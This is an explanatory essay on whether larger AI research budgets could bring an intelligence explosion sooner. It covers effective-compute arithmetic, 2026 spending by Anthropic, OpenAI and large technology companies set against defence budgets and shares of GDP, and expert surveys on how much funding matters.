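# AI research spending and the time to an intelligence explosion: what more money could speed up, and what it could not

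## What would it mean for money to bring an intelligence explosion forward?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems that do AI research, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Nobody has observed one, and AI researchers disagree about whether one can happen. Several leading AI companies are nevertheless trying to automate their own research, and they are spending very large sums. Whether spending more would bring an intelligence explosion forward depends on what the companies buy, how quickly research responds, and what else limits its pace.

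### From Good's machine to the present definition

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and people would fall far behind. He had already given a date, 1978, and a price for something similar in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He based the price on the neurons of the human cerebral cortex (some ten billion, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites). The figure was very high, though he conceded that fast electronics might make it an overestimate, and he called it "cheap at the price". He thought the great expense would be in reaching the latent intelligence of a baby,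 and that going on from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage.

Good's 1965 definition of an intelligence explosion is based on how clever the machine is, while the current one is based on the speed of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They distinguish two routes: AI systems could help to improve computing hardware, which usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, or they could improve software, which a company can use almost immediately. An explosion that needs only better software, on a fixed stock of hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion.

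Human-level AI is a different milestone from an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This definition leaves open how fast the next system follows. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) treats the arrival of human-level AI and a subsequent explosion as two claims that need separate evidence. An explosion could even come before human-level AI, because AI research is mostly digital work with clear measures of success, and companies may automate it before they automate most other jobs. Spending that brings human-level AI forward may therefore do little to bring an explosion forward.

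An intelligence explosion also differs from fast ordinary progress. The computing power that goes into the most demanding training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That rate is roughly steady, whereas an explosion would change the rate itself. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Some definitions blur this distinction. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI building ever better AI, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". Exponential growth means a constant percentage rate, and the inputs to AI already grow that way, so the wording hardly separates an explosion from current progress. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. METR (2026), an organisation that measures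 AI capabilities, found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the broader sense, counting cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains soon die away, as self-improvement without an explosion.

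*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if the technology's growth rate rises as the technology improves, while outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed. A doubling in the speed of progress would not qualify if it happened only because companies hired more people and bought more chips. Larger budgets could make a self-sustaining acceleration start sooner, but they could not substitute for one.

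### From dollars to capability

A company's research budget goes on researchers' pay, computing power for experiments, and data. The researchers think of a change, perhaps to a model's structure, the training procedure or the mix of training data. They usually test it on a small scale first, because a full training run is expensive. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A change that still works at large scale goes into the next big model, which then gets more out of each unit of computing power.

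Instead of looking for new ideas, the same company can train a larger model on more data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes both paths. On the hardware path, AI developers get more computing power by spending more or by waiting for hardware researchers to increase how much a dollar buys. On the software path, researchers find better methods. Both paths lead to more capable systems, which at some level of capability could do the work of any remote research employee at a leading AI company, and so could do the research themselves.

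In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past innovations and ran small tests of its own. It found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. Spending more on researchers' salaries may therefore achieve little without also spending more on their experiments.

The last link is also a process rather than a single event. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of the company's research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Higher economic output also finances further research, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback loop in its model.

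How much sooner extra money could bring an intelligence explosion depends heavily on what it is spent on. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as chips and data centres. Most of those assets also serve customers, so a company can double its capex without spending more on finding better methods.

### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute is computing power, usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ of them. Experiment compute is the compute used to test ideas, rather than to train a released model or answer users' questions.

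Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that gives the same capability for less compute. Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance. If a new method needs only C/3, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), write the gain as a function f(C) because it can vary with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design and found a gain of 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

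Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, then triples the budget a year later. Over that year, hardware improves so that a dollar buys 1.3 times as many FLOP, and algorithms improve threefold. Both of these improvement rates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

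| | First run | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | $100 million | $300 million | 3× |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3× |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9× |
| Algorithmic gain | 1 | 3 | 3× |
| Effective compute | 10²⁶ | 1.17 × 10²⁷ | 11.7× |

With a flat budget the company would still have had 3.9 times the effective compute. The larger training budget supplied the remaining factor of three. But the research behind the better algorithms also cost money, and the table does not include that spending.

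The threefold figure is far less certain than the arithmetic. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), collected the published estimates, whose error bars together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess was around tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Thin data are part of the reason for the uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks for later models that match earlier ones with less compute. In one such pair, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year, which is implausible. Ho also suspects that better data account for most of the progress, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word for it.

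### Three claims inside "funding bounds progress"

People who say that funding limits AI progress can mean that companies have good experiments to run, could hire the people and buy the chips to run them, and lack only the money. This is the simplest version of the claim and the easiest to check. If it is true, a company that doubles its budget should soon have about twice the staff and compute at much the same prices, and its research should speed up noticeably.

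Even when money is available, some inputs cannot be bought quickly. Chip factories and power stations take years to build. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out that using a given quantity of compute also takes time, power, hardware and engineering, which the usual formulas relating compute to performance leave out. A training run can take three months or more, and there is no obvious way to pay for a shorter wait. When an input is slow to expand, prices rise, delivery times are long and budgets go unspent. These signs are easier to see across the whole industry than in one company, because a rich company can outbid its rivals for engineers or chips, while the industry has to wait for more of them to exist.

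This claim also depends on the time frame. The number of data centres can barely change in six months but can change considerably in six years. In a study of AI in 2030, summarised in its *Epoch impact report 2025*, Epoch AI examined potential bottlenecks in compute, power and data and judged that each could probably be overcome. There could still be severe shortages within the next year.

The remaining claim is that money can buy everything needed, but each additional dollar buys less progress. Ord describes two reasons from the economics of research. Doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". New ideas also take more effort to find as a field uses up the easy ones, which economists call "fishing out". In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's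 *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell extends the first problem to millions of automated researchers, whose progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide and recombine their work.

Spending figures alone don't show whether progress is limited by an input that is slow to expand or by diminishing returns, because in both cases spending rises a lot and progress rises only a little. Telling them apart requires knowing what the money bought. If the budget doubled while the number of researchers and the available FLOP barely changed, the money went into higher prices. If staff and compute both doubled on schedule but the pace of algorithmic progress rose by only a fifth, returns are diminishing. The best evidence would be a large change in one company's budget that was unrelated to how promising its research looked, since investors tend to invest most when progress is already fast.

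Little of this information is public. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report, among other things, how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. They also caution that existing estimates measure research effort in different ways. Some economists measure it in dollars, which covers both labour and equipment, whereas Chan and colleagues count labour alone. Adding researchers without adding equipment achieves less than adding both, so an estimate of the returns to labour understates what a larger budget could do.

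### Two questions about dates

How much sooner more money would bring an intelligence explosion depends greatly on whether the question is about a single increase in spending or about growth in spending that continues or stops. Suppose that the growth in the table repeats every year, so that effective compute rises 11.7-fold annually, and that AI systems take over AI research once effective compute reaches some fixed level. Both assumptions are crude, but they make the difference easy to see.

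If the company triples its training budget once, on top of the planned growth, and then continues at the old growth rate, it moves ahead on the same path by log 3 / log 11.7 of a year, or a little over five months. The gain is the same whether the threshold was two years away or ten.

If instead the budget stops growing, the company still buys compute every year and benefits from better hardware and algorithms, but its effective compute rises only 3.9-fold annually. Reaching any given threshold then takes 1.8 times as long, so a threshold two years away becomes 3.6 years away, and one five years away becomes nine. Because the delay grows with the distance, a funding freeze can seem minor to someone who thinks the threshold is close and decisive to someone who thinks it is far off.

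In both calculations, algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of the budget, which is doubtful. Extra money for experiments might raise the rate, and a freeze might lower it. Ho thinks much of the measured gain comes from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger, so a company whose runs stopped growing would no longer get that extra improvement. However, he also notes that in the year before he wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

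## How much is spent on AI research, and how does it compare with defence?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, roughly three-quarters of what the Pentagon requested for its 2026 fiscal year. Spending on AI research is far smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading labs whose research spending outsiders can estimate, together probably spend around $60 billion a year on it, about a third of the Pentagon's research and development budget. Newspapers usually compare capital expenditure with defence spending. Research spending matters more for how fast AI improves, but there is much less evidence about it.

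### Capital expenditure

The Financial Times compiled the $725 billion total after the four companies' first-quarter results. It was 77% above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. In July Amazon raised its own plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the current total is probably higher. The money also pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and the four companies' data centres for search, advertising, social media or ordinary cloud customers.

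Capex also overlaps with what the AI laboratories spend, because the laboratories rent much of their compute from the same companies. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's payments to Google cover part of what Google spent on the chips, so adding Google's capex to Anthropic's compute bill counts the same chips twice. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, so Anthropic may be paying them partly with money they invested.

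### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on research

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public. R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's research and development expense at $9.74 billion for the first half of the year. That is more than any of seven large drug makers, including Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer, spent on ongoing research over the same six months.

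Most of the money went on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the half-year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cost at most another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or two-thirds of the compute bill, therefore went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier the share was about half. If all of that compute counts as research and development, at most $3.8 billion of the $9.74 billion is left for researchers' pay, data and everything else.

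The distinction between pay and compute is also becoming less informative, because part of the $5.93 billion is the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. When Claude writes research code, the cost of that labour is counted as compute. Anthropic does not publish this cost separately. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and gives no split between experiments and the training of released models.

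The best evidence on how AI companies divide their research and development compute between final training runs and other work is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It put OpenAI's spending on this compute at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

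To reach these figures, Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute expenses from press reports and estimated the rental cost of training each model that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It counted only the run that produced the released version. The other 90% therefore includes "derisking" runs, which are rehearsals to test whether a large run will work, and would also include any big run for an unreleased model. The remaining $4.5 billion is best read as an upper limit on experiment compute. The estimate covers one company in one year, although Epoch AI has since found that research and experiments cost more than final runs at other laboratories too.

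| | Pay, data and other costs | Experiments and other research compute | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | not published | about $4.5 billion | about $0.5 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most $3.8 billion | at least $5.9 billion, including final runs and internal use of Claude | not published separately |

The quoted cost of training a model usually covers only the final run. On the 2024 figures, that leaves out nine-tenths of the research compute. A rival that learns which methods worked can skip many of the leader's experiments and reproduce the model for a fraction of what the leader spent, so a budget large enough to copy the best model could be far too small to improve on it.

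OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. It is expected to list its shares next year at the earliest, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. But its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

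That fits reasonably well with another estimate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Epoch AI used a projection of about $9 billion for research compute in 2025, a little over half of the total. If the same share holds in 2026, OpenAI will spend about $27 billion on research compute.

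OpenAI and Anthropic together spend roughly $64 billion a year on research and development. At Anthropic, compute made up about 61% of this spending in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's proportions are similar, its whole research budget would be about $44 billion. Doubling Anthropic's half-year figure adds $19.5 billion. Every step could introduce a large error. For example, OpenAI may now be using a larger share of its compute to serve customers, and Anthropic's spending rose steeply after June.

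### Higher bills, and money still in the bank

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.86 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, an investment-research firm.

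In the third quarter, Anthropic's spending on compute grew faster than the computing power it bought. The company had earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion, so the bill rose by more than three-quarters in three months. Anthropic attributed its lower profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more per unit than capacity it ordered in advance. Using the compute bill to measure research effort would therefore overstate how much the effort grew. The accounts also don't show how the extra compute was divided between customers and researchers.

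Anthropic's future commitments are far larger. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts them at $895.4 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware spread the five largest deals over their terms and calculated that they would come to about $103 billion a year once everything has been delivered. The Korea Times, using an earlier version of the prospectus, reported that the company planned to spend $518 billion in the coming year. That is very unlikely to be right, because the company had spent under $9 billion on compute in the previous six months. Someone probably mistook a multi-year total for a single year's. Some of the spending is also optional, since either side can leave a SpaceXAI deal worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

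By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, described an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The company itself was selling 956 million of them, for about $79 billion before fees.

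Unspent money is one sign that an input is slow to expand, and Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more demand from customers than compute to serve them. This suggests that Anthropic would not have bought twice as many chips in 2026 even if it could have borrowed the money. But its unspent cash is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic may be holding it to pay bills that arrive when its contracts start. A laboratory with less access to investors could also be in a quite different position.

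### Government research and the $32 billion proposal

Governments spend much less on AI research than the leading companies do. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body set up by Congress, proposed raising US federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators repeated the figure in a policy roadmap. *Senate considers $32 billion yearly investment in artificial intelligence* (Çıtak, 2024) describes a programme that would have paid for a research effort across several agencies and for work on AI hardware and software, and that also covered social and ethical questions.

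Actual US federal spending on AI research was roughly $3 billion in 2024, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that favours a larger federal role. The figure is approximate because the government has no standard way of reporting what it spends on AI, the money is spread over more than 200 research programmes, and Congress often passes budgets late. Several agencies also received less than the amounts authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research.

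The commission chose $32 billion because that was about what the federal government spent on biomedical research. It did not estimate how much research AI needed, and SCSP calls the figure a spending goal rather than a strategic end. In 2024, $32 billion was more than six times what OpenAI spent on research compute, but in 2026 it is only a little more than the $27 billion estimated above for OpenAI alone.

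Governments and companies also fund different kinds of research. The five agencies that spend most on AI research include the National Institutes of Health and NASA, which presumably spend much of that money applying AI to medicine and space rather than improving general-purpose models. SCSP argues that government should pay for work whose returns are too slow or uncertain for companies. Its example is reinforcement learning (training by reward), which the National Science Foundation funded in the 1980s and companies now use to train chatbots. Research that takes this long to produce results can be very important without changing the date of an intelligence explosion that might happen within a few years.

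### Defence budgets, and the comparison with Meta

The Pentagon requested about $962 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. In January President Trump called for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles the standard international figures, put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024, of which the United States spent $997 billion.

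The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included about $179 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation. Most of this pays for designing, building and testing particular aircraft, missiles and ships, and a much smaller part pays for science. AI laboratories' research budgets are similarly mixed, since they include final training runs, which are closer to building a product than to investigating an idea.

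The Pentagon's spending on AI is harder to measure. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but about $9.4 billion of that was for drone aircraft, and a drone is mostly an airframe, an engine and sensors. A year earlier it had requested $1.8 billion under the heading of artificial intelligence. Much of the difference comes from what the Pentagon chose to include, so the two figures don't show that military AI spending rose sevenfold in a year. Both are well below what the two laboratories probably spend on research.

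Press reports have also compared Meta's planned capital expenditure of $145 billion in 2026 with national military budgets, and the arithmetic is correct. In SIPRI's figures for 2024, only the United States, China and Russia spent more than that on their militaries, and Russia was only slightly ahead at an estimated $149 billion. Germany was fourth at $88.5 billion.

The two kinds of spending differ, though, because a military budget goes largely on things used up within the year, such as wages, fuel and maintenance, while Meta's capex leaves out its staff and electricity. If the comparison covers only equipment, Meta looks even larger. NATO asks its members to spend at least a fifth of their defence budgets on major equipment. If Germany spent a third, that would be about $30 billion, roughly a fifth of Meta's plan.

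However, if Meta's data centres and chips last five years on average, its 2026 purchases cost about $29 billion for each year of use, which is no longer in the same range as the largest military budgets. Unlike an army buying tanks, Meta also expects its equipment to earn money, for example by choosing which adverts to show. The comparison shows that one company can buy equipment on a scale that few governments can match, but it doesn't show how much Meta spends on looking for better ways to build AI.

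### Shares of GDP

Dollar figures from different decades are hard to compare, so people who compare AI to the large government projects of the last century usually express the cost as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. The usual figure for Apollo, which took astronauts to the Moon, is about 0.8%, but that is close to NASA's whole budget in 1966, and the Moon programme was only about half of it.

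Chan and colleagues state that AI companies are investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. They rely on a blog post from November 2025 and give no separate shares. More recent data support the claim if all of the investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking counts. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Isabel Juniewicz finds that this investment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.2% for the peaks of the Manhattan Project and Apollo added together.

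But part of the 1.4% may be investment that companies would have made without an AI boom, because the share was already 0.7% before it doubled and Juniewicz's headline refers to computing infrastructure in general. The boom itself might account for only the additional 0.7 points, which is still more than the Manhattan Project's share and slightly less than NASA's at its peak.

The table converts the main figures into shares of GDP, taking US GDP in 2026 as about $32 trillion. The Manhattan and Apollo rows instead start from each project's share of GDP and show what that share would come to today.

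| Spending | What it covers | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request, fiscal 2026 | Everything | $962 billion | 3.0% |
| Four technology companies, planned for 2026 | Capex worldwide | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| US computing infrastructure, first quarter of 2026 | Investment | about $450 billion a year | 1.4% |
| Apollo-era NASA at its peak | Everything | equivalent to $260 billion | 0.8% |
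| Pentagon research and development, fiscal 2026 | Research, development and testing | $179 billion | 0.6% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | Everything | equivalent to $130 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Research (rough estimate) | $64 billion | 0.2% |
| The commission's proposal | Non-defence AI research | $32 billion | 0.1% |
| Pentagon autonomy request, fiscal 2026 | Mostly drones | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |
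| Federal non-defence AI research, 2024 | Research | $3 billion | 0.01% |

The four companies' 2.3% is higher than the 1.4% for the whole country partly because they also build abroad and buy things other than computers.

AI spending is 1.4% of GDP or more, but spending on AI research is only something like 0.2%, and the Pentagon's research budget is nearly three times as large as that. Most of the other AI spending is on equipment that companies bought to serve customers, which can pay for itself. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on the compute that served its paying customers. An investor who doesn't believe an intelligence explosion is possible could therefore still pay to build far more data centres than any government would fund as research.

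The same correction should apply to the historical projects, and it changes their order again. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium. If everything else counts as research, the research cost less than 0.1% of GDP even in the peak year, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already spending a larger share. The popular comparison is therefore between two construction programmes, although the exact line between research and production is hard to draw because the Manhattan Project's factories were themselves experiments.

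The largest gap in the AI figures is Google, whose accounts do not separate research on AI models from the rest of its business. The estimate also omits Meta, xAI and every Chinese laboratory. If all of them together spent twice as much on research as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the total would be about $190 billion a year, slightly more than the Pentagon's research and development request.

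## What did AI researchers expect larger budgets to achieve?

In 2009, a small group of specialists in human-level AI expected funding of $100 billion a year to bring it forward by only a few years. In 2022, a much larger group of AI researchers estimated that with half the funding, the field would have made about a third less progress over the previous decade. These answers imply very different returns to money, and both are guesses about hypothetical funding levels that nobody has observed.

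### $100 billion a year, as imagined in 2009

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the views of 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade child, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human intelligence. They gave one set of dates for existing funding and another for a world in which research on general AI received $100 billion a year.

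AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary of the survey's results, reports median estimates of a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A hypothetical $100 billion in funding moved respondents' predictions by only a few years. If "a few" means four, the wait from 2009 to the 50% date falls from 31 years to 27, which requires progress to be about 15% faster.

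Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes for human has to hide the ways it is cleverer. A machine that can do original science could presumably also do AI research, so Nobel-quality science is closer to an intelligence explosion than the Turing test is.

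Because of a typo, some respondents saw a budget of $1 billion instead of the intended $100 billion. This weakens the finding about money, since the results combine answers about both budgets. If the people who saw the smaller figure expected a smaller effect, the results understate what the others expected from $100 billion.

The sample was also very small, at 21 people, and not typical of the field. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and one was a patent attorney. AI Impacts thinks people who went to such a conference were probably unusually optimistic about dates. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a 2006 poll that supports this. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the academic AI researchers polled chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

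It is hard to tell which way this optimism biased the answers about funding. Someone who expects success by 2040 without extra funding can expect more money to bring it forward by at most 31 years. But a pessimist who thinks the field lacks its basic ideas might expect more money not to bring it forward at all.

### How the respondents' reasons have held up

Many of the 21 thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, which large budgets would not produce. Several thought so much money would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Others expected funders to back the wrong projects. Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were probably sincere, because the people who expressed them would have gained most from the money. But research on human-level AI was a small part of the AI field in 2009, so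 these researchers could reasonably have expected most of a $100 billion programme to go to others.

The history of the Transformer partly supports the view that ideas come from a few people. Eight researchers described it in *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017, and they trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight chips. But those figures leave out earlier experiments, and because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, researchers needed much larger budgets to show how good the idea was.

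Researchers still disagree about whether missing theory is the obstacle. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 52% thought that artificial general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. The sample is small, and those who think a breakthrough is necessary may also think a larger budget would help find it.

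The fear that money would go to the wrong approach seems more justified for 2009 than for later years. Several respondents wanted modest grants for many groups instead of a crash programme, and pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was well funded but followed a single paradigm and failed. Companies have since made rapid progress by concentrating enormous sums on one approach, large neural networks, but they raised their spending in stages, after smaller networks had already worked. The 2009 respondents mostly favoured designs that combined many techniques, and the most popular single technique was probability theory. If a government had spent $100 billion that year following their advice, most of the money would probably not have gone to the methods that later succeeded.

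One respondent argued that general AI would grow out of tools built on earlier tools, and that even a crash project would have to wait for those tools to mature. That argument has held up well. Chip makers spent years improving graphics processors for video games before AI companies bought them in bulk, so AI researchers got much cheaper computing without paying for most of its development. Once AI companies became the chip industry's largest customers, their spending could speed up the development of tools too, but new factories still take years to build.

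The worry about administration is hard to test because companies ended up spending most of the money, rather than committees awarding it as grants, and company researchers have less reason to write grant applications. But competition between companies has had a drawback that the 2009 respondents did not mention. The leading companies publish less and less at the main AI conferences, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers elsewhere may therefore repeat experiments whose results a competitor already knows.

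AI research budgets have probably reached the level that respondents were asked to imagine. $100 billion in 2009 is worth about $150 billion today, and the rough estimate above for all AI laboratories is $190 billion a year, though about two-thirds of that is a guess. Much of this money buys computing power, but none of the reasons that Goertzel and colleagues list concerns computing power. If respondents pictured $100 billion going mainly to salaries and grants, they were judging a different programme from the one companies eventually funded.

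### The Turing test as a partial check

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, gave several language models a Turing test in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then decided which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act out a persona, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time.

By that standard, the milestone arrived about fifteen years before the median date. But respondents may have had a harder test in mind. When some asked what "Turing test" meant, Baum and his co-authors encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

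The result also came before the largest budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, a twentieth of the $100 billion in the question. The respondents could therefore have been right that the extra money would make little difference, but wrong about how hard the test was. They had also given a 10% chance of success by 2020, so a pass in 2025 was well within the range they thought possible.

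Even if a success followed an increase in funding, it would be hard to tell how much the money contributed, because investors paid for larger budgets partly in response to progress. Chips also became cheaper over the same years, and companies collected far more text to train on. Isolating the effect of funding would require comparing the past decade with the same decade on a smaller budget. AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine that smaller-budget decade.

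### Half of each input

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. One set of questions covered five inputs to AI progress: researchers' effort, cheaper computing, work on training data, funding, and better algorithms. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one input. Far fewer than 2,778 people answered this set, because each respondent received a random selection of the survey's questions.

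The surveyed researchers thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress the most. Halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, with funding and training data in between. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the exact wording of the questions and the median answers from the year before.

| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress, 2022 | Place in 2023 |
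|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% | Largest loss |
| Training data | Half the effort on the size and availability of datasets | 50% | In between |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, such as insights coming half as often | 50% | One of the two smallest |
| Funding | Half the budget in academic and industry laboratories | 35% | In between |
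| Researchers' effort | Half as many researchers of the same quality | 25% | One of the two smallest |

Algorithms dropped from joint second place to the bottom two in about a year, although the decade the surveys asked about had shifted by only one year. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and its success may have led researchers to give scale more of the credit. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new conferences wherever they compared them.

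Computing may have come first partly because of how the question defined "half". In the imagined scenario, costs fall about half as far on a logarithmic scale, leaving hardware four times as expensive as it really was. A laboratory that spent the same amount every year would have finished the period with a quarter of the computing power, and would have had about 40% as much over the whole period. This is a larger cut than in the other questions, which reduced their inputs to 50%. Even so, cheaper computing did not rank far above the other inputs. Grace and colleagues think the answers for the five inputs are too similar to support the common belief that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress.

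The inputs also overlap because funding pays for researchers, datasets and computers. Halving funding should therefore reduce progress at least as much as halving any one of them. The 2022 median estimates fit this for researchers, but they showed a larger loss of progress from halving training data than from halving funding. Respondents may have assumed that a laboratory with half the money would have cut something else first, or that much of the data would have been free.

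Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because many more than expected answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% for funding would mean that AI laboratories with half the money would have achieved nothing in ten years. People who gave that answer may have read the question backwards and stated how much progress would remain, in which case they meant that the cut would make no difference. An answer of 50% means the same on either reading. Someone who assumed, without much thought, that half the input gives half the progress would also answer 50%. Two of the five medians in 2022 were exactly 50%.

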